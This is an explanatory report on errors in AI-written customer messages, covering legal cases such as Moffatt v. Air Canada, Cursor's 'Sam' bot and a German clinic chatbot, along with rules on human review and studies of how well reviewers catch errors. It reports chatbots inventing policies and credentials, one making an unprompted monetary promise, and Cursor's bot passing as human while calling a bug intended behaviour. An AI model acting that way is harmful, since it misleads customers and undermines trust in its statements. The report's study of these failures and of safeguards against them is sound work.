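# Human review and rule-based checking of AI-written customer messages

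## What goes wrong in AI-written customer messages, and who answers for it

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Companies use LLMs to answer customers by chat and email, and increasingly to act on the company's behalf. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists handling queries, processing refunds, recommending products and managing marketing campaigns among the jobs that businesses now give to AI. Some of the messages AI writes to customers are wrong. To catch these before they are sent, organisations have relied mainly on people who read the text and ordinary software that checks it against fixed rules. How well these safeguards can work depends on the kinds of errors the messages contain, and how much a company should spend on them depends partly on who pays for the errors they miss.

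### How a model comes to state a false policy

When a customer writes in, the software around the model combines the company's standing instructions (the prompt), the customer's message and often other material into one text. The model then computes how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Training has shaped the probabilities so that likely continuations resemble what people write and what human raters preferred, but no step in this process checks whether a sentence is true.

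A model's training text contains many refund policies, most of which sound alike, with a time limit, a form and a fee. A model with no information about a particular shop can therefore still write a typical refund policy for it, and a false policy reads as smoothly as a true one. Such output is usually called a hallucination, meaning that it reads as fact but is false or unsupported by the sources the model was given. Human agents often hesitate or hedge when they are guessing, but a model's guess may carry no such signal.

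The common way to reduce these errors is to give the model the company's own documents. A search program finds passages that seem relevant to the customer's question and adds them to the model's input, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Errors become rarer because the correct wording is now in the input, and repeating it is usually the most likely continuation. But the search program may still fetch an outdated version of the policy or miss the page with the exception. If the passages don't answer the customer's question, the model can fill the gap with a typical answer. It may also combine two correct passages into a claim that neither contains.

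A German court ruled on an error of that last sort in 2026, though in web search rather than customer service. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries shown with its search results, had associated two publishing companies with scams and subscription traps. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the Regional Court of Munich found that the system had confused the publishers with other, disreputable firms, and that none of the linked sources made the connection. The court issued a temporary injunction, which Google noted is not yet final.

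### Six kinds of error

It helps to sort these errors by what would reveal them, so that a checker knows where to look. In an invented example, a customer buys a $420 airline ticket and cancels it 30 hours after booking. The airline gives a full refund within 24 hours of booking and charges a $75 fee after that, so the customer is due $345. A model writes a draft (a message not yet sent to the customer) that is courteous and cites the 24-hour rule but promises the full $420.

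| Kind of error | How it could look in this case | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact about the customer's record | The draft gives the fare as $240 | The booking record |
| Wrong statement of policy | The draft gives the refund window as 48 hours | The written policy |
| Right policy, wrongly applied | The draft cites the 24-hour rule and grants a full refund at 30 hours | The record and the policy together, and a comparison of the two |
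| Unauthorised promise | The draft adds a $50 voucher that no rule provides for | The limits on what the company lets its agents offer |
| Omission | The draft leaves out the $75 fee | The policy and the customer's message, read for what the reply lacks |
| Unsuitable tone | The draft ends on a cheerful note to someone who cancelled because of a death | A reader's sense of the situation |

The $420 draft contains a right policy wrongly applied. Its rule is correct and so is its fare, and a checker who held only the policy, or only the booking record, would find nothing to object to. The mistake shows up when someone sets 30 hours against 24. (The kinds overlap, of course. Once the airline sends the message, the misapplied rule is also a promise of $75 that the policy doesn't allow.)

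A message can fail a customer through omission even if every sentence in it is true. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by lawyers, gives the example of a bank customer who types "I dispute this transaction" and gets a polite, accurate reply that is useless because the statement never reaches the department that handles disputes. A test for false statements alone would pass that reply. Under the US rule Regulation E, a bank must follow a set procedure once a customer gives qualifying notice of an error in an electronic transfer, and that notice can be oral. Whether a chatbot message qualifies depends on its content, the channel and the bank's disclosures.

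### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about a company's liability for its chatbot began on 11 November 2022, nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died that day, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The facts that follow come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

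Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or who had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, which had the opposite rule, that the rate was not available once travel was complete. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the ordinary price, applied for the reduction on 17 November, and was still emailing the airline in February, when a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt got no refund and claimed $880.

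In the table's terms, this was a wrong statement of policy, and one click would have revealed the error. The decision does not establish that it was a hallucination, so writers who cite the case as an early LLM failure are making an assumption. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and in November 2022 it could well have been a system that returned answers somebody had written in advance.

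Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The first quotation is his paraphrase, although retellings often attribute it to the airline. In his view, the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply.

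Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its representation was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the representation negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
5. The reliance caused the customer a loss.

The duty arose from the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown last-minute at full fare.

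The negligence standard required Air Canada to take reasonable care to ensure that its representations were accurate and not misleading, and Rivers found that it had not. The airline argued that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that it had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He did not describe what care would have been enough, so a company can't tell from the decision whether a human reviewer or an automatic test would have protected it.

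Damages came to $650.88 in Canadian dollars, the difference between the $1,630.36 that Rivers took Moffatt to have paid and the $979.48 that two bereavement tickets would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The two fares that the decision lists add up to $1,640.36, so there seems to be a $10 slip in the airline's favour.)

The ruling has limited reach. A small-claims tribunal decided the case on evidence that the airline barely contested. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but didn't file the relevant part, so its contractual defence failed for lack of proof. Rivers compensated someone who had reasonably relied on a misstatement and lost money as a result. He did not hold that a chatbot's mistakes bind the company as if they were contract terms. The invented refund customer would have a harder time meeting these five elements,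 having cancelled before the $420 promise existed, and would need to show a loss caused by believing the message.

### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, Anysphere, the company behind the AI coding assistant Cursor, was using an AI system to answer support email under the name "Sam". Users who switched between devices were logged out, and some wrote in to ask why. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that "Sam" replied that the logouts were expected behaviour under a new login policy. The email, which eWeek quotes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

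Anysphere had no such rule. Cofounder Michael Truell told users they were free to use Cursor on several machines, in a post reproduced in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. He apologised for the "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating whether a recent change to session security had caused the logouts. By then users were reporting that they had cancelled their subscriptions, though nobody seems to have published a count.

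The invented rule did a second kind of harm because customers were reporting a probable bug and the reply described it as intended behaviour, a serious mistake in handling a bug report. Any employee who knew the product could have spotted the error by reading the email.

According to dev.ua, Truell said that Anysphere had refunded the user, that it now clearly labelled AI responses in email support, and that it would keep using AI as the first filter for that email. Labelling addressed the widespread complaint among users that "Sam" had passed for a human, but it does not correct a false policy in the AI's reply.

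### A clinic's chatbot in court

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, gave a more thorough judgment on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose two managing directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". On 3 April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. When asked two follow-up questions, it gave two more titles, specialist in aesthetic medicine and specialist in aesthetic treatments. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist.

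Both sides agreed that the website's own texts contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications. Aesthetify claimed that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on those texts and similar company material. The association could not confirm this, but if it is true, the case is a clear example of a model producing a falsehood from accurate documents.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers were not the company's own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously by statistical calculation, and that nobody could have foreseen this answer. The judges disagreed. They considered the chatbot a technical means that the company used to communicate with potential patients and over which it had sufficient control. As proof of control, they pointed to the company's response to the association's warning letter. Aesthetify had the chatbot switched off and then reworked, adding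 a prompt instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist and a keyword filter that suppressed the same word in the output.

The company also argued that the public knows such systems make mistakes and checks their answers. The court found no evidence of this and thought the opposite more likely, since people generally believe machines make fewer mistakes than humans. If they didn't, the judges added, the company would hardly have put a chatbot on its website.

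Unlike Rivers, the judges also said what the company should have done. They wrote that Aesthetify would have lost even under the more lenient rules it wanted. They reasoned that patients choosing a cosmetic doctor will obviously ask about qualifications, so a false answer was foreseeable. Since the fix was so easy afterwards, the company could reasonably have made it before the launch. This comes close to requiring companies to test predictable questions in advance, at least in health care, where the court applied especially strict standards. The court left open whether the same would hold if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question.

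Aesthetify had at some point truthfully advertised that other doctors on its staff held specialist titles. A filter that suppresses the word would also block a correct answer about them.

The court ordered the company to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000, and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final in June 2026. The clinic's chatbot and Cursor's both went wrong in April 2025. The two cases show that such errors happen and what can follow from them, but not how often a current model makes them.

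### Promises that nobody authorised

A company might accept responsibility for the facts its chatbot states but object that the chatbot had no authority to waive a fee or grant a refund. The Mondaq commentary treats this objection as good but narrow. Lack of authority may well mean that the message changed no contract, but the message can still mislead a customer who relies on it, count as an unfair or deceptive practice, or cause someone to miss a deadline. The commentary also notes that a chatbot may describe a general rule accurately and apply it wrongly to the person asking, which is almost exactly the fault in the $420 draft. A warning that answers may contain errors is only one factor, and it matters less when the chatbot works inside a customer's account and answers without qualification.

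Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company can also be bound by a deal its agent had no power to make, if the company's own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe the agent had that power. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa applies the doctrine to a small British business whose chatbot reportedly issued a coupon for 80% off after a customer had spent an hour persuading it. The customer ordered goods worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled the order. The story rests on a social media post, and the hour of haggling makes it harder to argue that the customer's belief was reasonable. The polite refund email would be a better test of the doctrine because it was unprompted and specific to the customer's booking.

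Regulators and legislators have mostly sided with the customer. In March 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which treats a firm as responsible for an AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. Jasper Wong, writing in *Counsel* magazine, considers it still an open question in British law whether chatbot providers owe customers a duty of care for negligent misstatements. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no decided US case like the Canadian and German ones. But in 2025 California passed AB 316, which bars defendants in civil suits from pleading that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they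 can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

By contrast, a Chinese court ruled for the developer of an AI app that gave false information. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked the app about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, City News Service reports, its reply included a promise of 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong and advice to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI has no civil legal status and cannot make a binding declaration of intent, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and Gowling WLG adds that neither side appealed. Rivers had also refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person, but for him that was why the company was responsible. The difference lies largely in the facts, since Liang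 was using a general-purpose app to look up a university unconnected with its developer, while Moffatt was asking an airline about its own fares. A company that writes to its own customers about its own refunds is much closer to Air Canada's position.

Such a company has good reason to catch the $420 draft before the customer reads it, and the two safeguards for this are human review and rule-based checking. In human review, a person reads what the model has written and can correct or stop it. The strictest form is prior approval, in which nothing is sent until a named person accepts it. Rule-based checking, or deterministic validation, tests the model's output with code that always returns the same result for the same input.

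## Kinds of human review and the rules that require them

Human review can mean several arrangements, which differ mainly in when a person reads the message. The timing matters because a reviewer who reads the message after the customer does can't stop an error from reaching the customer.

| Kind of review | Who acts, and when | What the reviewer has to go on | Can the reviewer stop the message? |
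|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A named person, before any message goes out | The draft, and whatever records and policies the company's software shows beside it | Yes, since nothing goes out until that person accepts it |
| Selective review | A reviewer, before some messages go out, after a random draw or a risk estimate has picked them | The same material, sometimes with the reason for the pick | Yes for the drafts picked, no for the rest |
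| Audit after sending | An auditor, hours or weeks later, usually on a sample | The message and what followed it, such as replies, complaints and payments | No, but the auditor can have the error corrected and the system changed |
| Review at the customer's request | An employee, after the customer has objected | The customer's objection, often with facts the model never had | No, but the employee can reverse the decision |

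In the airline example, prior approval catches the $420 draft if the reviewer opens the booking record and checks the 30 hours against the 24-hour rule. Selective review catches it only if the airline's method picks that draft. A rule that holds every refund above $400 would pick it, but raising the threshold to $500 would let it through. If an auditor finds the message a week later, the airline must either pay the extra $75 or take back a promise. But the auditor may also notice that the model keeps misapplying the 24-hour rule and have that fixed before it affects more customers.

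Review at the customer's request would probably miss this error, because few people dispute a refund that is too large. The customer would complain later, when $345 arrived. If the model had charged the $75 fee to someone who cancelled after 20 hours, that customer might well have objected. So this kind of review mostly finds errors that hurt the customer, and only those the customer recognises.

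Regulators and engineers often say a human is *in the loop* when a person must act before the system's output takes effect, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Prior approval puts a human in the loop for every message, while selective review does so only for the drafts it holds back. A supervisor who watches live chats is on the loop. An auditor who reads last week's emails is neither in the loop nor on it for those emails.

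### Where the definitions blur

An agent who clicks "send" on forty drafts an hour has 90 seconds for each. This counts as prior approval because no message goes out without the click, but the definition doesn't specify what the agent has to check. A company can therefore truthfully say that a person approves every message even if nobody checks the refunds. To catch the $420 draft, the agent has to find the booking and cancellation times, work out the gap and compare it with the policy. That may be possible in 90 seconds if the screen shows both times next to the draft. If the agent has to look them up in another program, there is probably no time to do so, and the agent checks little more than tone and spelling.

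Templates raise a different problem because nobody approves the individual messages. Suppose a manager approves the wording of a refund email, with gaps for the name and the amount, and software then sends it to thousands of customers. Errors will lie in what the manager never saw, which is the amount and the choice of template for each customer. Sending a faultless full-refund template to someone who cancelled after 30 hours repeats the mistake in the $420 draft. The manager's approval still has value if ordinary software fills the gaps, because the rest of the wording can't change. If a model may rephrase the template to suit each customer, the manager has approved only one example of what the model might write.

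Customers in a live chat expect an answer within seconds, and having an employee approve each reply first would take too long. An employee can watch several chats at once, but the customer has usually read a false sentence by the time the employee steps in, so the employee can at best correct it before the customer acts on it. The company can also hold back certain replies, such as anything that promises money, and tell the customer that a colleague will confirm. This selective review delays only the customers whose questions trigger it. Testing a chatbot on predictable questions before launch, which the court in Hamm came close to requiring, is also useful, but it tests the system without checking the messages that real customers will receive.

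### The argument for making review compulsory

The case for compulsory review has four premises:

1. The firm answers for what the message says.
2. Nobody can predict which messages the model will get wrong.
3. A competent person who read the message would notice the error.
4. Stopping an error before sending costs less than repairing it afterwards.

If all four are true, a firm should have a competent person read every message before it goes out.

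Of the four claims, only the one about who is responsible for the message is a question of law. Air Canada was held responsible and the developer of the Chinese app was not, so the answer depends on the country and on the firm's relationship with the reader. The other three claims are empirical, and each could hold for only some models, groups of reviewers or kinds of message.

Errors are harder to predict in a single message than across a kind of message. The same model can answer the same question correctly in one chat and wrongly in the next, but the judges in Hamm, for instance, considered the clinic chatbot's false answer foreseeable. A firm that can tell which kinds of message are risky has a reason to review selectively, checking those closely and the others less.

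Whether a competent person would notice the error depends on what they can see and how carefully they look. Anyone who knew the product would have noticed that Cursor's one-device rule was wrong, but nobody can tell from the email alone that the $420 promise is wrong.

The cost of repairing a mistake varies even more. The airline can repair its mistake for $75 and an apology, but a clinic that has told a patient to double a dose of medicine may be unable to repair the harm. A comparison with the cost of review also has to include the time spent reading correct messages, because a reviewer has to read every message to find the wrong ones.

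Even if we grant all four premises, the argument assumes that no cheaper check would catch the same errors. That is false for the $420 draft, since a few lines of code can compare 30 with 24. And even if firms should review every message, it doesn't follow that the law should make them. A firm that pays for its own errors already has a reason to look for them, so the more completely the first premise holds, the less a legal duty adds. A legal duty makes most sense where liability works badly, for instance where each customer's loss is too small to sue over, where customers never learn that the message was wrong, or where money can't undo the harm. Banking, securities and medicine have plenty of such cases, and regulators in all three have written rules on review.

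### Hong Kong's two circulars

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, wrote to all of them on 19 August 2024 about generative AI in applications that deal with customers. Under the HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), banks should adopt a human-in-the-loop approach "during the early stage" of deploying such an application. At that time, banks used generative AI mostly for internal work such as coding and staff chatbots, and had hardly begun to use it with customers.

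The circular explains "human in the loop" as a human retaining control of the decision-making process to ensure that the model's outputs are accurate and not misleading. This is looser than the usual definition. A bank could argue that an employee who limits the chatbot's topics, tests it and monitors it retains control without reading each reply. But it's hard to see how anyone could ensure accuracy without reading the replies, and a cautious bank would take the circular to require prior approval.

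The HKMA gives no test for when the early stage ends. It lists human in the loop under model validation, which suggests that the early review may be meant to measure how often the system goes wrong. In that case, a bank can reasonably stop reviewing messages once it knows the error rate and finds it acceptable. But if the review is meant to protect each customer, it is as justified in the third year as in the first, unless the system has improved. A bank has to decide for itself which purpose its review serves and what error rate it would accept.

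The circular also covers review at the customer's request. During the early stage, banks should, as far as practicable, let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for a person to intervene in its decisions. A bank that can't offer an opt-out should give customers a way to have those decisions reviewed. Banks should also disclose that they use generative AI and explain its limitations. Customers who don't know that a model made a decision have less reason to ask for a review. The HKMA's definition of hallucination includes output that is incomplete or lacks important information, so a reviewer who follows it has to check for omissions as well as false statements.

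All of this is worded as "should" and "expects", and the letter specifies no penalty. The letter is best described as a strong recommendation from an authority that banks can't easily ignore. The HKMA's register of circulars lists it as current.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued its own circular on 12 November 2024, effective immediately. The SFC had seen securities firms using language models for several purposes, including answering clients through chatbots, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024). IQ-EQ's *Use of generative AI language models by financial institutions* explains that firms may apply the circular in proportion to the risk and impact of each use, and that the SFC counts investment recommendations, advice and research as high-risk. The law firm MinterEllison titled its summary *SFC Stresses the Importance of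 Human Oversight in Using AI in High-Risk Cases*, based on the circular's treatment of those uses.

So the HKMA ties human review to the age of the application, while the SFC ties its demands to what the application does. The difference would show with a chatbot that has been recommending funds for three years. On the HKMA's wording its early stage is presumably over, but on the SFC's approach it is as risky as on its first day. Conversely, a new chatbot that only explains a brokerage's fees would call for a human in the loop under the HKMA's test and might get by with lighter controls under the SFC's. (The two circulars address different licence holders, so the comparison is between ways of writing a rule.)

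Clifford Chance presents the SFC circular as guidance on how firms can comply with existing obligations, while Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024) describes new requirements and expects other financial regulators to follow the SFC's example. The difference may matter little in practice, because a firm that ignored guidance on how to meet a binding duty would have trouble showing that it had met the duty.

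### California's exemption for reviewed messages

Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), a clinic, hospital or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and clear instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the message (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Legislators added this exception by amendment (Medical Board of California, 2024). The law has applied since 1 January 2025 (*State Member Board Briefs*, *Journal of Medical Regulation*, 2025).

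A clinic that wants to send an AI-written explanation of a blood test can therefore either send it unread, with the disclaimer and the contact instructions, or have a doctor read it first and leave both out. The contact instructions make it easier for a patient to ask a person to look at the message, so the clinic is in effect choosing between prior approval and review at the patient's request.

The more a clinic dislikes the disclaimer, perhaps because it thinks patients will distrust a message labelled as AI-written, the more incentive it has to pay for a doctor's time. The exemption gives no incentive to a clinic that doesn't mind the label. If the doctor skims the text and misses an error, the patient gets the error without the warning that might have prompted a second look. That patient is arguably worse off than one who receives an unread message with the disclaimer.

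The law doesn't cover messages unrelated to clinical information, such as those about appointments or billing, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024). It therefore wouldn't require a disclaimer or human review for a clinic's version of the $420 email that promised a refund of a consultation fee.

A second California law, signed on 30 September 2026, is stricter but covers fewer messages. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the text and notes that most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year. AB 1979 bars clinics from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that requires a professional licence. Clinics must also take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever an AI system's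 output informs a patient's care. The law exempts communication that involves no professional judgment, including reminders and automatic notices that a patient's record has changed.

Together, the two laws seem to divide a clinic's messages into three groups. A reminder can go out with no human involved. A message that gives clinical information but doesn't involve professional judgment can go out without human review if it has a disclaimer. A message in which the AI itself diagnoses or prescribes can't lawfully go out on the AI's authority alone, even with a disclaimer. The last two groups will be hard to tell apart, because an explanation of a patient's blood test easily becomes an opinion about what the result means for that patient.

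Mia Bonta, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1979, was sceptical about human review. In a statement that the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) reprints, she cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had support from a systematically biased model, and concluded that having a human in the loop "is not a panacea". The study didn't measure how well doctors check messages, but it gives some reason to doubt AB 3030's rule that a message needs no warning once a provider has read it. AB 1979 doesn't fully answer her worry either. It protects providers' ability to disagree with the machine, which clinicians in such a study presumably already had.

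### FINRA's rule of 25 readers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory body for broker-dealers in the United States, the firms that trade securities for customers. Unlike the California and Hong Kong regulators, it requires prior approval for a large class of messages. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication". An appropriately qualified registered principal, a supervisor registered with FINRA for that role, must approve it before the firm uses it. A message that reaches 25 or fewer is "correspondence". The firm must supervise its correspondence, but it can design its own procedures for doing so and doesn't need a principal to approve each letter.

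Counting readers makes sense when people do the writing. An error in a mailing misleads thousands of customers rather than the one who receives a personal letter, and the firm can practically have a principal read the mailing because there is only one text. This reasoning fails for a language model, which could give the same false account of a fee to 1,000 customers in 1,000 separately worded emails. Each email would count as correspondence, but together they would do as much damage as a mailing. The definition depends on how many people receive "a communication" and sets no limit on how much two messages may differ and still be the same one.

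Many customer service messages would not need prior approval. Messages are exempt if they neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. Posts in interactive online forums are also exempt. The firm must still supervise both as it does correspondence. A notice about a refunded fee would normally be exempt, even if the firm sent it to every customer.

Rule 2210 also covers templates. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, but they needn't refile a template if they have changed only the statistics and some kinds of factual narrative. FINRA thus accepts an earlier check as long as the rest of the wording stays the same, which isn't guaranteed when a model rephrases freely.

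In July 2026 FINRA proposed ending mandatory prior approval of retail communications. Under Regulatory Notice 26-14 (FINRA, 2026), each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which categories need a principal's approval before use. The notice lists eight factors for firms to consider, including the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the text, the presence of performance data, any history of problems, and whether the message appears tailored to a particular person. FINRA doesn't say whether tailoring calls for more or less review, but if firms treat it as a risk, they will review personalised messages more closely. Such messages usually get lighter review when the rules depend on the number of readers.

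A firm that chose not to approve every message in advance would have to train its staff, monitor whether they followed the procedures, and keep evidence of the training and monitoring. In effect, it would replace prior approval of every message with selective review and audits. Firms could still approve every message if they found that cheaper or better suited to their business.

AI was one of FINRA's main reasons. Firms find it hard to tell which standard applies to an AI-generated message, because that depends on how widely the message is distributed and whether it is promotional. FINRA adds that the potential speed and volume of such messages make this harder. Some commenters also argued that requiring a principal's approval doesn't fit with using AI extensively to review communications. But a firm that sends ten times as many messages at the same error rate also sends ten times as many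 errors, and it becomes less practical for a person to read every message.

FINRA expects no material loss of protection for investors because its content standards would stay the same and firms would remain fully responsible for what they send. That expectation relies heavily on responsibility as a deterrent. A coalition of state regulators has instead urged FINRA to monitor broker-dealers' use of AI and social media more closely, according to *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026), published three days after the comment period closed on 11 September.

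Prior approval remains compulsory for now. Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review* says the change would need a separate filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the SEC's consent. The SEC approved a different amendment to Rule 2210 in October 2026. The National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns* explains that this amendment allows certain projections of investment performance. It does not change the prior-approval requirement.

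The same notice gives figures relevant to whether a competent person would notice the errors. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 4,501 retail communications that firms had filed before using them and judged 24% noncompliant. They also reviewed 172,898 that firms had filed after first use and judged 10% noncompliant. Rule 2210 requires a principal (a qualified supervisor) to approve a communication before the firm files it. If firms followed the rule, investors received roughly 17,000 communications that a principal had approved and FINRA's staff later judged noncompliant.

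New firms did much worse. Of the 1,295 communications they filed under the special first-year requirement, 69% were noncompliant. These made up about four-fifths of all failures among messages filed before use. The new firms' principals held the necessary qualifications, so the most likely explanation is that the principals had less practice with FINRA's standards, though new firms may also have written worse drafts.

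These figures don't give an error rate for reviewers of AI drafts. FINRA doesn't separate AI-written messages from the rest, and "noncompliant" could mean anything from a missing disclosure to a seriously misleading claim. Firms file only certain kinds of communication, many of them about investment funds, where the standards are more complicated than an airline's refund policy. Above all, nobody recorded how many faults the principals corrected before filing, so the figures cover only the faults that remained after approval.

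## How well reviewers catch errors in AI drafts

FINRA's staff could count only the faults that remained after approval. To learn what share of errors a reviewer catches, researchers have to know beforehand which drafts are wrong. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues had doctors answer patients' messages with the help of AI-written drafts, a few of which they knew contained serious errors. The task closely resembles prior approval in customer service.

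### Four wrong drafts out of eighteen

The participants were 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each handled 18 messages from fictitious patients, and the draft replies to four of them contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

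In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four AI drafts that contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and the average doctor missed about two thirds of the wrong drafts. Only five noticed the error involving ketoacidosis. One doctor corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one message with an error.

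For each draft, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the incorrect message unedited. That is at most nine doctors per draft, but at least 13 missed the error, so at least four edited the message without correcting it. A company that treated edits as evidence of checking would count those doctors as careful reviewers.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental workload, 75% considered them safe and 70% accurate. Yet the average participant had missed two or three of the four errors. A company therefore learns little about the quality of its drafts or its review by asking reviewers whether they trust the system.

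The study was small, and its four errors can't represent everything a model gets wrong. Every doctor worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many of the same mistakes they would have made writing from scratch. For example, a doctor who hasn't heard of the new vaccination guidance will give the old guidance even without a draft. The doctors also weren't answering real patients, which may have made them less careful.

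It's also hard to say whether reviewers would catch more or fewer errors in refund emails. The $420 draft may be easier to check because it takes only simple arithmetic, whereas most of the errors the doctors had to catch called for medical judgment. But it may be harder because an airline agent also needs the booking record, while a doctor could recognise ketoacidosis from the patient's message alone.

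### How a draft changes the reply

In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists in Boston first answered questions from simulated cancer patients by themselves, and later edited drafts by GPT-4 until they considered them acceptable to send. The doctors judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was. The experiment took place in 2023, and models have improved greatly since, so these error rates are out of date.

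The finding about how drafts affected the doctors' replies is probably less dated. The replies they wrote unaided averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also much closer in content to GPT-4's drafts than to the unaided replies. GPT-4's drafts gave more education and advice on self-care than the doctors' unaided replies, but were less likely to tell the patient to come in for an examination.

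The doctors also agreed with one another more when they started from a draft. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. The doctors presumably agreed because they had started from the same text, so they would tend to share its mistakes. Chen and colleagues suspected that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment of the patient rather than using the model to phrase their own.

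### Newer and more favourable results

Reviewers did better in some later studies. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical model from Google. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They identified most of the hallucinations, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. In one case, the model's response described a heart scan abnormality that wasn't in the scan report. A cardiologist can check such a finding against the report, which is already open. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, though, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

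In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising physicians accepted an AI system's messages to patients, with or without edits, in 93.3% of simulated scenarios. They saw no clinically significant reason to edit the AI's message in 55% of scenarios, compared with 58.3% for messages by primary care physicians and 45% for those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. So the AI's messages seemed about as good to them as their colleagues'. The acceptance rate doesn't show how often the physicians were right to accept a message, because messages with errors they missed also count as accepted.

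*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found that the drafts clinicians used had fewer errors (0.27 per draft, compared with 0.69). An automatic checker counted the errors, and it raised some false alarms. Clinicians can catch errors by ignoring bad drafts, but this works best on obvious flaws, and the researchers had expected subtler errors of clinical reasoning to slip through. A customer service agent may have less freedom than a doctor to ignore drafts, especially if the employer sets a target that can't be met without them.

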